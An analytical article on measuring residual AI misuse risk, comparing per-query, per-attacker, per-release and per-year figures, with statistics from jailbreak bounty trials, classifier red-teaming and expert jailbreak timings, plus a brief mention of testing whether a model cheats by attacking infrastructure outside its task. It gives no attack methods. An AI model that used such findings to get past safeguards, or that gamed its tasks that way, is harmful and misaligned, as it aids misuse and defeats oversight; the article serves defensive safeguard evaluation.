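# Units of residual misuse risk: per query, per attacker, per model release and per year

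## What a residual misuse risk figure counts

Residual misuse risk is the risk of deliberate harmful use that remains once an AI model's safeguards are in place. It is a concern for models capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Before offering such a model to the public, a developer adds safeguards, tests them, and then has to state how much risk remains. People express this risk in at least four ways: as a rate per query, a chance per attacker, a probability per model release, or an expected number of deaths per year. All four figures can be correct for the same model on the same day and still differ by many orders of magnitude, because they count different things.

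### Safeguards, bypasses and the risk that remains

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests safeguards on leading models, groups them by what they do in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the defences working over time.

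Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer with the kind of safeguards they expect leading companies to use. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate models, called classifiers, to screen each request and response. It also verifies customers' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, pays for reports of vulnerabilities, and updates its models every 24 hours to fix them.

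A bypass, also called a jailbreak, happens when someone gets a safeguarded model to give harmful help that it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets past the safeguards for most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that the method be automatic or trivial for a person to apply and that the answers match those of the unrestricted model. A raw count of bypasses is hard to interpret because it gives an isolated bypass that yields one answer the same weight as a universal jailbreak that yields as many as its owner requests.

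Some risk remains after testing because skilled testers usually get through. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak in every system AISI had tested. Of two systems released six months apart, one took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak and the other took more than 7 hours. In a later test, the research organisation FAR.AI put four leading models through identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. The safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried, but this doesn't show that they would withstand others.

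Testing before launch also ends while people keep using the model. After release, a much larger group can look for holes in the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues point out that someone who finds one may share it without being an attacker. Safeguard coverage is also patchy. AISI found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak. A developer could eliminate all this risk by making the model refuse everything, but then nobody would have a reason to use it.

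### The counted event and the denominator

Every risk figure is a fraction, even when the person quoting it states only one part. The numerator counts an event, which can be a bypass, a useful answer, a successful attack or a death. The denominator is the unit the analyst counts those events per, which can be a query, an attacker, a release or a year.

The four events happen in sequence, and not every case reaches the next one. A bypass produces text that the model should have withheld. That text may be wrong, or too technical for the person who asked for it, and AISI gives this warning about its own jailbreak timings. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues have the developer grade every response from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). Someone with a useful answer still needs materials, skill and persistence to carry out a successful attack. The number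 of people killed in a successful attack could range from none to thousands.

The denominators also need definitions. A query is one request to the model. An attacker is a person or small group making a sustained effort to cause serious harm, and an attempt is that attacker's whole project, which may involve thousands of queries. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at more than two weeks of work by a novice. Someone who types one harmful question out of curiosity therefore adds to a per-query figure but not to a per-attacker one. A release is one model version available through stated channels, from launch to withdrawal, so it may last a few months or several years.

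"A 1% risk" has no meaning until the speaker names both the event and the denominator. The table gives four readings of it, using invented volumes to show how much they differ.

| What "1%" could mean | Counted event | Denominator | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful query in 100 gets a useful answer | Useful answer | Harmful query | An attacker who sends 1,000 harmful queries gets 10 useful answers on average |
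| One attacker in 100 succeeds | Successful attack | Attacker | With 50 attackers a year, one successful attack every two years on average |
| One release in 100 contributes to an attack | At least one successful attack | Release | With five releases a year, one such release every 20 years on average |
| One year in 100 sees an attack | At least one successful attack | Year | One such year per century on average |

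"Per query" is ambiguous because it can mean per harmful query or per query of any kind. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and the model gives useful answers to 1% of the harmful ones, the rate is 1 in 100 harmful queries, or 1 in 10 million queries of any kind.

The phrase "residual risk" does not specify a unit either. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out business tasks, defines it as the fraction of risky test runs in which a guardrail allows a forbidden final action or fails to correct it sufficiently. Researchers assembled the set of runs, and a set with a larger share of difficult runs would give the same guardrail a worse score. The figure involves no attackers or period of time. In *R-BED*, a framework for evaluating AI systems that he says has not yet been empirically validated, Srivastava (2026) asks analysts to choose the exposure unit, such as a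 request, session, transaction or decision, before calculating anything. That rule is sensible and easy to follow, whether or not the rest of the framework proves valid.

### Probability, frequency and expected value

Two figures can share a counted event and a denominator and still be different kinds of number.

A probability is the chance that something happens, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. For example, a release might have a probability of 0.02, or 2%, of contributing to at least one successful attack before the developer withdraws it. More attackers or weaker safeguards would raise that probability, but never above 1.

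A frequency is a number of events per unit of time, so unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. If 400 attackers a year use a model to help them extort companies and 1% of them succeed, the frequency is 4 successful attacks per year. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is about 0.98 for λ = 4 and 0.0198 for λ = 0.02. Analysts can therefore treat the frequency as an approximate probability for rare catastrophes, but not for common crimes.

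An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, and otherwise nothing happens. Expected annual deaths are 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, although about 98 years in 100 have no deaths and the other two have 5,000 each. A hazard that reliably kills 100 people every year has the same expected value, but a government would prepare for it quite differently. Partly for this sort of reason, Srivastava keeps expected loss separate from stressed loss (under bad conditions) and tail loss (in the worst cases). He also restricts averaging to harms with a true numerical scale, such as deaths, which generally excludes damage to a company's reputation.

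All three kinds of number appear in the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose. Simplified, it reads:

risk per year = a × p × D

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the expected damage per success. With 20 attempts a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and 5,000 deaths per success, a × p is 0.02 expected successful attacks per year, and a × p × D is 100 expected deaths per year. The figures 0.001, 0.02 and 100 all describe the same situation in different units.

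### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

Risk analysts faced the problem of choosing a denominator long before AI. Crouch and Wilson, in their 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis*, plotted accidental deaths in coal mining between 1950 and 1970 in two ways. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), who retell the case in *Science, Values, and Risk*, report that mines became much less risky per ton of coal and marginally riskier per employee over that period.

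The numbers come from Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose 36%, from 1.33 to 1.81. Official counts from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) support the rise. MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 260 among 144,480 in 1970, or 1.33 and 1.80 per thousand. The per-ton figures match less closely. Dividing MSHA's deaths by Laird's tonnages gives 1.25 and 0.43 deaths per million tons, though the fall is about as steep.

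But single-year rates are noisy. The rate per thousand miners fell from 1.78 in 1951 to 1.27 in 1971, while five-year averages from the same MSHA table, which are more reliable, rose 22%, from 1.44 in 1950–54 to 1.76 in 1966–70. So the increase looks real, but its size depends a lot on which years are compared.

The two trends are consistent because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner multiplied by miners per ton. New machinery let the mines keep up production with far fewer people. On Laird's tonnages, a million tons took about 940 miners in 1950 and about 240 in 1970. Each remaining miner ran a higher risk, but the same amount of coal took only about a quarter as many miners.

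Both measures are valid. An official who has to secure a given amount of coal with the fewest deaths needs deaths per ton, while a miner weighing up the job, or a union bargaining over safety rules, needs deaths per miner. Crouch and Wilson draw much the same distinction, between a national point of view and a labour leader's. Laird objects that this treats the total as the public interest and the miner's own risk as special pleading, which is an unstated value judgement by the analyst. He also doubts their remedy of showing the decision-maker both measures, because somebody has to think of the second one and no step in the method of risk assessment ensures that anybody will.

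An AI model's rate of misuse per query can fall while the total rises. Suppose a model handles 100 million queries in one year and gives useful answers to 50 harmful ones. The next year it handles 400 million and gives 100 such answers. The rate has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25 per million queries, but the number of such answers has doubled. Growth in harmless traffic could explain the entire drop in the rate, even if the safeguards stayed the same. To tell whether the safeguards improved, an engineer would need to divide by the number of harmful queries instead, while a public health official would need the yearly total.

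### Who produces each figure

Different people tend to produce the four AI figures, each to inform their own decision. Practice varies between companies, and Clymer and colleagues describe how the work fits together at a hypothetical developer.

Rates per query come from the teams that build classifiers. They run a classifier over a labelled set of requests, then count the harmful ones it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks. Because a classifier screens requests one at a time, these rates are well suited to deciding where to set the cut-off and whether a new version is better than the old one.

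Red teams, which a developer pays to try to break its safeguards, supply the evidence about attackers. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, each member works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent, adding hours for every account ban the member would have received. The plot shows how much time it takes to get harmful requests fulfilled. Before anyone can state a chance of success per attacker, threat experts still have to estimate how long attackers persist and how their chance of success grows with time spent. A developer can use the result to decide which weakness to fix first and whether the safeguards meet the requirement it set for them.

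Whoever decides whether to launch, delay or restrict a model needs a risk figure for the whole release. The hypothetical developer launches only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. It keeps testing after launch, and if a test predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. But the threshold may be set in expected deaths per year, and the decision-maker cannot calculate the release's total risk from an annual figure without knowing how long the model will stay available.

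Risk modellers produce the annual figure by combining the red team's hours with expert estimates of how many attempts occur and how much damage a success does. They then subtract the risk that would exist if nobody deployed the model, which leaves the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this kind of risk model as the link between safeguard tests and deployment decisions. A board or a regulator can compare the annual figure with its risk tolerance, the highest level of risk it says it will accept in a stated unit, much as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. The annual figure is the furthest from what anyone has measured, and Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

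## Measuring a rate per query

A developer measures a rate per query by sending queries to the safeguarded model, deciding which responses count as failures, and dividing the number of failures by the number of queries. The hardest part is choosing the queries. "Per query" can mean per query of any kind, per harmful query, or per query that red-teamers send while looking for a bypass.

### From responses to a rate

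The developer first needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describe the company's rule in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their test questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model without safeguards answers each question, and language models turn its answers into a rubric of key points. Language models then check the safeguarded model's response against the rubric. The response counts as harmful if it earns at least half the score of the model without safeguards.

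The developer also has to set the classifier's cut-off, the score above which it blocks an exchange. A lower cut-off blocks more exchanges, both harmful and harmless, so miss rates are only comparable between classifiers with similar false-alarm rates. For their first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues chose cut-offs that led to refusals on 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

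### Three denominators called "per query"

Production traffic is everything that customers send, nearly all of it harmless. Rates over this traffic usually count refusals, because developers can see when a query is refused. Anthropic ran the newest system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. These two rates would differ little because harmful queries are so rare, but only the first includes correct refusals.

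To measure the rate of bypasses per query, the developer would have to sample unflagged conversations and grade them, because a harmful query that gets past the classifier looks like any other unflagged query. Measuring a low bypass rate would take an enormous sample. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the first generation of these safeguards, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. The rise was not statistically significant. If bypasses occurred once in a million queries, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain none.

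To avoid this problem, developers build a test set of only harmful queries. When Anthropic sent Claude Opus 4.1 single requests that violated its usage policy, 98.76% of the responses were harmless, plus or minus 0.29 points. The failure rate was 1.24%, or about 1 in 80. Anthropic tested the first generation of classifiers on a harder set, 10,000 synthetic prompts it had generated to get past safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate of those prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

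The 4.4% came from harder prompts on different subjects, so it doesn't mean that the classifiers made Claude worse than Opus 4.1. As with LatentRiskBench, the result depends on the mix of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the error rates on one of its safety benchmarks, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, do not represent average production traffic.

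The third denominator is the number of red-team queries. Red-teamers send many variations on an idea, including failed attempts, harmless probes and near misses. The developer usually counts the working attacks that red-teamers find, not each response that should have been a refusal.

| Denominator | Example | Counted event | Events per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All production traffic | Newest classifier system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refusal | 0.5 |
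| Harmful queries only | Claude Opus 4.1, single requests | Response that is not harmless | 12.4 |
| Red-team queries | Newest classifier system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attack that answers most of the test questions | 0.005 |

The red-team rate is the lowest of the three, even though red-teamers try hardest, because they have to produce much more than one bad response to succeed.

### The Constitutional Classifiers++ trials

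Cunningham and colleagues report red-team trials of four successive systems. The first, which they call the last-generation system, used separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The second replaced them with one "exchange" classifier that reads a response together with its prompt. The third added a first-stage classifier that uses less compute, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The fourth, the production-grade system, starts with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute.

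Anthropic paid members of the public to attack each system. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The reward increased with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with each answer earning at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. The discovery rate is the number of these vulnerabilities divided by the number of red-team queries.

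| System | Model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | Discovery time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 27 hours on average, for the four attacks that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 100 hours, for the one attack that answered all eight |
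| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 33 hours on average, for high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Production-grade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 30 hours, for the one high-risk vulnerability |

The last rate works out at 1 vulnerability per 198,000 queries. A single high-risk vulnerability involves at least six useful answers, and attacks that got useful answers to five questions or fewer don't count. The number of queries that drew a harmful response must therefore be higher than the number of vulnerabilities, possibly much higher, so this rate is not the chance that a harmful query gets a useful answer.

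Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak may depend on the definition of "universal". Anthropic states that no red-teamer has yet discovered one for the production-grade system. In the trial results, a universal attack is one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, and nobody found one. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a looser definition from earlier work, under which a universal jailbreak consistently gets answers to a majority of the target queries. The one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify.

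Cunningham and colleagues include in the denominator only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people who had joined the programme for free access to the model. This filter is reasonable, since harmless traffic would otherwise dilute the rate, but it also excludes the queries of any red-teamer skilled enough to keep their refusal rate at 5% or below.

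A public demonstration of the first-generation classifiers in February 2025 illustrates how much a rate per query can depend on which users are counted. Four participants got through all eight questions, though Anthropic judged only one of their methods to be clearly universal. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, after excluding everyone who hadn't passed at least one question. With all users included, there were 13,960 people and more than 800,000 chats. The same four successes against the same classifiers come to about 0.013 per thousand chats on the first count and 0.005 on the second.

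### What the discovery times measure

The exchange and two-stage systems have almost identical rates, 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand, and Cunningham and colleagues describe them as matching. Their discovery times, 100 hours and 33 hours, measure different things. The 100 hours is how long one red-teamer reported taking to develop an attack that got answers to all eight questions. The 33 hours is an average over high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which got answers to all eight.

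A fairer comparison uses the average time to find a high-risk vulnerability in each system. Red-teamers found two in the exchange system, and one took 100 hours, so the average must be at least 50 hours. Cunningham and colleagues confirm that the average was lower for the two-stage system, so red-teamers who succeeded against it did so faster on average. This is weak evidence, though, because the exchange system's average comes from only two self-reported times.

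The trials also changed between the two systems. For the two-stage system and the production-grade system, Anthropic gave red-teamers sample questions and rubrics, replaced four of the eight target questions, and paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones. It also let participants query the model without spending credits. Better guidance probably shortened discovery times. Participants may have sent more queries per idea because queries were free, which would lower the rate per query even if the safeguards were no stronger. These changes make it hard to say how much of either difference comes from the classifiers.

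Someone who works for 200 hours and finds nothing adds queries to the rate's denominator but doesn't change the average discovery time, which includes only successes. In the production-grade trial, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total, based on server logs, and the person who found the one vulnerability reported spending 30. These hours were measured differently, but if the finder sent queries at the average pace of about 114 an hour, finding the vulnerability took roughly 3,400 queries. The rate is 1 in 198,000 when everyone's queries are counted, but would be about 1 in 3,400 if only the finder's were.

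All of these figures describe participants in the bounty programme. Expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues report these attacks in a footnote, and the 5 in 569,000 figure does not include them.

### Confidence intervals for rare bypasses

Each of these rates is based on only 1 to 13 events, so chance could have changed them considerably. The paper's text gives no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the counts.

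The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If the true rate is r per query and red-teamers send n independent queries, the expected number of vulnerabilities is rn, and the probability of seeing exactly k is e^(−rn)(rn)^k / k!. A 95% interval covers the rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance.

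With one event, the limits for rn are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing these limits by 198,000 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 events per thousand queries, so the upper limit is about 220 times the lower one. The other systems have more events and narrower intervals.

| System | Events and queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
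| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production-grade | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production-grade system has the lowest measured rate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but all four intervals overlap, so its true rate could be higher than the last-generation system's.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is real, so it helps to test the difference directly. Suppose the first and last systems had the same true rate. The first received 695,000 of the 893,000 queries sent to the two, or 78%, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 78% chance of being in the first system. The chance of at least 13 being there is about 15%, so this isn't strong evidence that the newest system is better. If we combine the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities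 in 993,000 queries, the corresponding chance falls to about 4.5%. This is better evidence that the new designs improved on the old one, though the calculation ignores the changes to the trials and assumes that queries are independent.

Efficiency, as well as robustness, is a reason to use the new systems. The production-grade system adds only 3.5% as much computation as the last-generation one does. Since its rate is probably no worse, that saving may be enough for an engineer to choose it.

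### Zero events and dependent queries

A test that finds no failures in n independent queries does not show that the true rate is zero. The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n. This limit is the rate r at which the chance of seeing no failures would be 5%. Setting (1 − r)^n = 0.05 gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is nearly 3.

No red-teamer got all eight answers from the production-grade system in 198,000 queries. By the rule of three, the rate of such successes could be as high as 3 in 198,000, or 1 in 66,000. No one succeeded against the two-stage system in 569,000 queries either, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 190,000. Yet the outside experts found universal jailbreaks for that system. The limit applies only to more queries of the kind already tested, from similar people using similar tools, so it didn't rule out those jailbreaks.

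OpenAI makes a similar point about a different risk, that a model will cheat by attacking infrastructure outside its assigned task. It saw no such attacks in one test of GPT-6 Astra, but warned that a zero rate there does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real-world settings.

The Poisson interval and the rule of three also assume that queries are independent, but red-team queries are not. One person may send thousands of small variations on a single idea. Nearly all of them will fail if the idea is hopeless, and if it works, that person can often adapt it into a second and a third attack. Statisticians call this clustering, and it means that 198,000 queries provide less information than 198,000 independent trials would.

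Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 people had found the 13 vulnerabilities in the last-generation system, an average of 2.6 each. The independent events would then be the 5 people, not the 13 vulnerabilities, so the measured rate would stay the same but its interval would widen. The Poisson limits for 5 events are 1.62 and 11.67. Multiplying them by 2.6 and dividing by 695,000 gives an interval of 0.006 to 0.044 per thousand queries, compared with 0.010 to 0.032 when all 13 vulnerabilities count as independent.

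Clustering weakens a zero result as well. If 200 people had sent the 198,000 queries and each had tried five distinct ideas, there would be about 1,000 independent trials. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 successes per 1,000 ideas, which is more relevant to an attacker with a new idea than 1 in 66,000 queries. A developer can narrow the uncertainty much more by recruiting more people with different skills than by collecting more queries from the same people. For the same reason, a trial report should state how many people took part and how many of them succeeded.

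### One in 100,000 of what?

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably be able to help people without a biology background replicate known biological threats. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that "99% or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough and that OpenAI needed near perfection. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) connects the remark to systems for detecting and preventing harmful use, while Fortune (2025) connects it to highly accurate testing systems. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published the same day, describes refusal training, monitoring, account suspensions and red-teaming, but sets no target rate for any of them.

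Heidecke probably meant that even a detector that caught 99.999% of cases would not be good enough, since 99% is a success rate and one in 100,000 only makes sense here as a failure rate. But Heidecke didn't specify what the cases are, and the choice of denominator matters a great deal.

A standard of fewer than 1 failure per 100,000 queries is very demanding if it counts only harmful queries. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on about 1,240 per 100,000 in Anthropic's test, although that test covered many kinds of harm, most much less serious than biological weapons. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test 300,000 independent harmful queries without a failure to show that a model meets the standard. With one failure, the developer would need about 474,000.

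If the cases are queries of any kind, the standard could be trivial to meet. If one query in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, even a model that had no safeguards and answered every harmful query would achieve that rate. On this reading, Heidecke would be right that the figure is insufficient, but it would not measure the quality of the safeguards.

The Constitutional Classifiers++ trials measure a third rate, high-risk vulnerabilities per red-team query. Three of the four systems have measured rates below 1 per 100,000, but their true rates could be above that, because the upper limits of their intervals lie between 2 and 3.2 per 100,000.

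Heidecke also told Axios that human monitoring and enforcement would have to catch harmful uses that automated detection misses, quickly enough to prevent the harm. If human reviewers catch some of these in time, even a detector's miss rate per harmful query would overstate the rate of successful misuse. Under any of these readings, the number of failures per year would also depend on the volume of use over a model's release.

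### Where a rate per query helps

Classifier teams can compare two versions most reliably by testing both on the same queries, because most of the uncertainty about real attackers then affects both equally. Cunningham and colleagues do this with about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teamers whose data they had not used in training. They adjusted every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, replayed the exchanges, and compared how many harmful ones each classifier let through. The best probe let through about 1.4%. They used the same test to choose how many of the model's layers the probe should read and how to combine it with a second classifier. A developer can repeat such a test in an afternoon for every new design, which would be impossible with a bounty programme.

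The set of queries can still favour one model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own cyber jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* explains that OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to break earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. An attack selected because it worked on an old model will tend to work less well on any new one. To check that the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each evaluation from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

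Harmful-only rates also show when a new version does worse than an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved the results. A developer can act on a result like this before launch without knowing how many attackers exist or what they might do.

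A rate per query is a poor measure of the risk from attackers who keep trying, because someone who fails can change the query and send it again. OpenAI accounts for this in a separate test by giving an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counting the model as safe only if it withstands all of them.

Attackers can also share what they find. Red-teamers needed 198,000 queries in total to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade system. But anyone who then learned the method could expect answers to at least six of the eight questions without repeating the search. Until the developer fixed the vulnerability, their rate would be closer to 75% than to 1 in 198,000. The discovery rate includes the vulnerability only once, however many people use it.

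The harm from a bypass varies too. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two bypass methods on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other, so someone using the first would in effect be using a much weaker model. Anthropic now also rates jailbreaks by severity, and found no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1. The discovery rate doesn't reflect such differences among attacks that reach half the rubric score on six questions.

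## Estimating the chance that a determined attacker succeeds

The simplest way to get from a rate per query to a chance per attacker is to treat every query as a separate try with the same odds. If each query has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, all n of an attacker's queries fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who sends 100 queries has a 1% chance of a bypass, one who sends 5,000 has a 39% chance, and one who sends 50,000 has a 99% chance. A rate that reassures the classifier's developers can therefore still give a persistent attacker good odds. The calculation is a useful first check, but its assumptions are wrong in ways that can change the answer completely, with some errors making the estimate too high and others making it too low.

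### Where the repeated-attempt formula fails

Attackers learn from refusals, so their later queries tend to be better than their first. If the bypass rate started at 1 in 10,000 queries and doubled after every 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one bypass within 5,000 queries would be more than 95%, compared with 39% if the rate stayed constant.

Account bans lower an attacker's chance of success by reducing n, the number of queries they can send. An attacker who opens ten accounts and loses each one after 100 queries sends only 1,000 queries, which brings the chance down to about 10%.

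Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose one in ten finds a bypass once per 1,000 queries on average and the other nine never find one. The average rate across attackers is still 1 in 10,000 queries, but only about 10% of attackers succeed within 5,000 queries, because nearly all the skilled ones do and more queries don't help the others.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a project needs answers to ten questions, and the model answers nine of them half the time but never answers the tenth. The average rate is 45% per query, so according to the formula, a bypass is almost certain within a few queries. However many bypasses the attacker gets, they will never have all ten answers.

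The biggest error comes from universal jailbreaks. The formula gives the chance of one bypass, but an attacker may need many. OpenAI says it is less worried about a single biological answer slipping past one layer of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The same per-query rate can give very different chances of getting that help, depending on whether a bypass can be reused. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers and sends 5,000 queries, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bypass. If every answer takes a fresh bypass, the chance of getting all 20 is practically zero. If the first bypass works for everything, the chance is about 39%, because the other 19 answers take only 19 more queries.

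A developer can avoid some of these problems by directly measuring the chance that an attacker succeeds over many attempts. OpenAI does this in the test mentioned earlier, which plots how often the model withstands all n attacks as n increases. The automated attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy over several turns, so the curve includes some of the learning that the formula leaves out. But OpenAI runs this test without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production, so the curve doesn't show the chance that an attacker gets past the whole system.

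### The February 2025 challenge in several units

Anthropic's public challenge, mentioned earlier, provides data on real people instead of invented rates. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the first-generation classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to pass them all with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed all eight levels, on the sixth and seventh days.

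Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on their 300,000 chats, and that all 13,960 users together spent at least 10,000 hours on 800,000 chats. These totals are rounded, so the rates below are approximate.

| Denominator | Participants who passed at least one question | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 success in 75,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
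| Person | 1 in 85 | 1 in 3,490 |
| Hour of effort | 1 in 925 | 1 in 2,500 |
| System tested | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

A classifier engineer might quote 1 in 75,000 and a journalist might report that people broke the system within a week, and both would be right. The last row is an observation about a single system, not an estimate of a probability, but a developer who needs to know whether anyone at all will break the system learns more from it than from the first row.

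The data don't confirm the repeated-attempt formula, because the per-chat rate of 1 in 75,000 and the per-participant rate of 1 in 85 come from the same totals and so have to agree. The 339 participants averaged about 885 chats each, and with p at 1 in 75,000 the formula gives each of them a 1.2% chance, which is almost exactly 1 in 85.

The timing of the successes is a better test. All four came on the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the probability of this would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. So the chance of finishing probably rose during the week. Learning is the obvious explanation, but the prizes may have attracted more effort, and working through eight levels takes time anyway.

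Four successes are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval, calculated by the same method as for the rates per query, runs from about 1 in 310 to 1 in 33 participants. In an earlier bounty programme, Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of the classifiers for up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the chance per participant could still have been as high as 1 in 61. That is compatible with the February challenge, where the one clearly universal jailbreak gives a rate of 1 in 339 participants. However, the prototype refused far more harmless requests and was probably harder to get past.

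The figure of 1 in 85 doesn't apply directly to a real attacker. The participants had two advantages. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas an attacker would have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week instead of fixing weaknesses as people found them. On the other hand, the 339 participants spent only about 11 hours each on average, and someone seriously trying to make a chemical weapon would have reason to spend much longer. Success also meant getting eight detailed answers, which is still far short of carrying out an attack.

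### Hours as a measure of effort

The figure of 1 in 85 describes people who spent about 11 hours each. At the same steady rate of one success per 925 hours, someone who spends 80 hours has a 1 − e^(−80/925) chance of succeeding, or about 8%. With 300 hours, the chance is about 28%. These figures ignore learning and differences in skill, but time is a better scale here than the number of queries, because getting past a refusal, opening a new account after a ban and searching for a published jailbreak all take time. Analysts can add up these hours and compare the total with how long an attacker is prepared to continue.

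AISI publishes how long its own experts take to get past the safeguards. The table combines figures on these tests from AISI's trends report, *State of Jailbreaks* (a talk by AISI's Xander Davies), The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| System | Type of request | Expert time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
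| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same unnamed model | Other harmful categories | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyber misuse | Often within hours |

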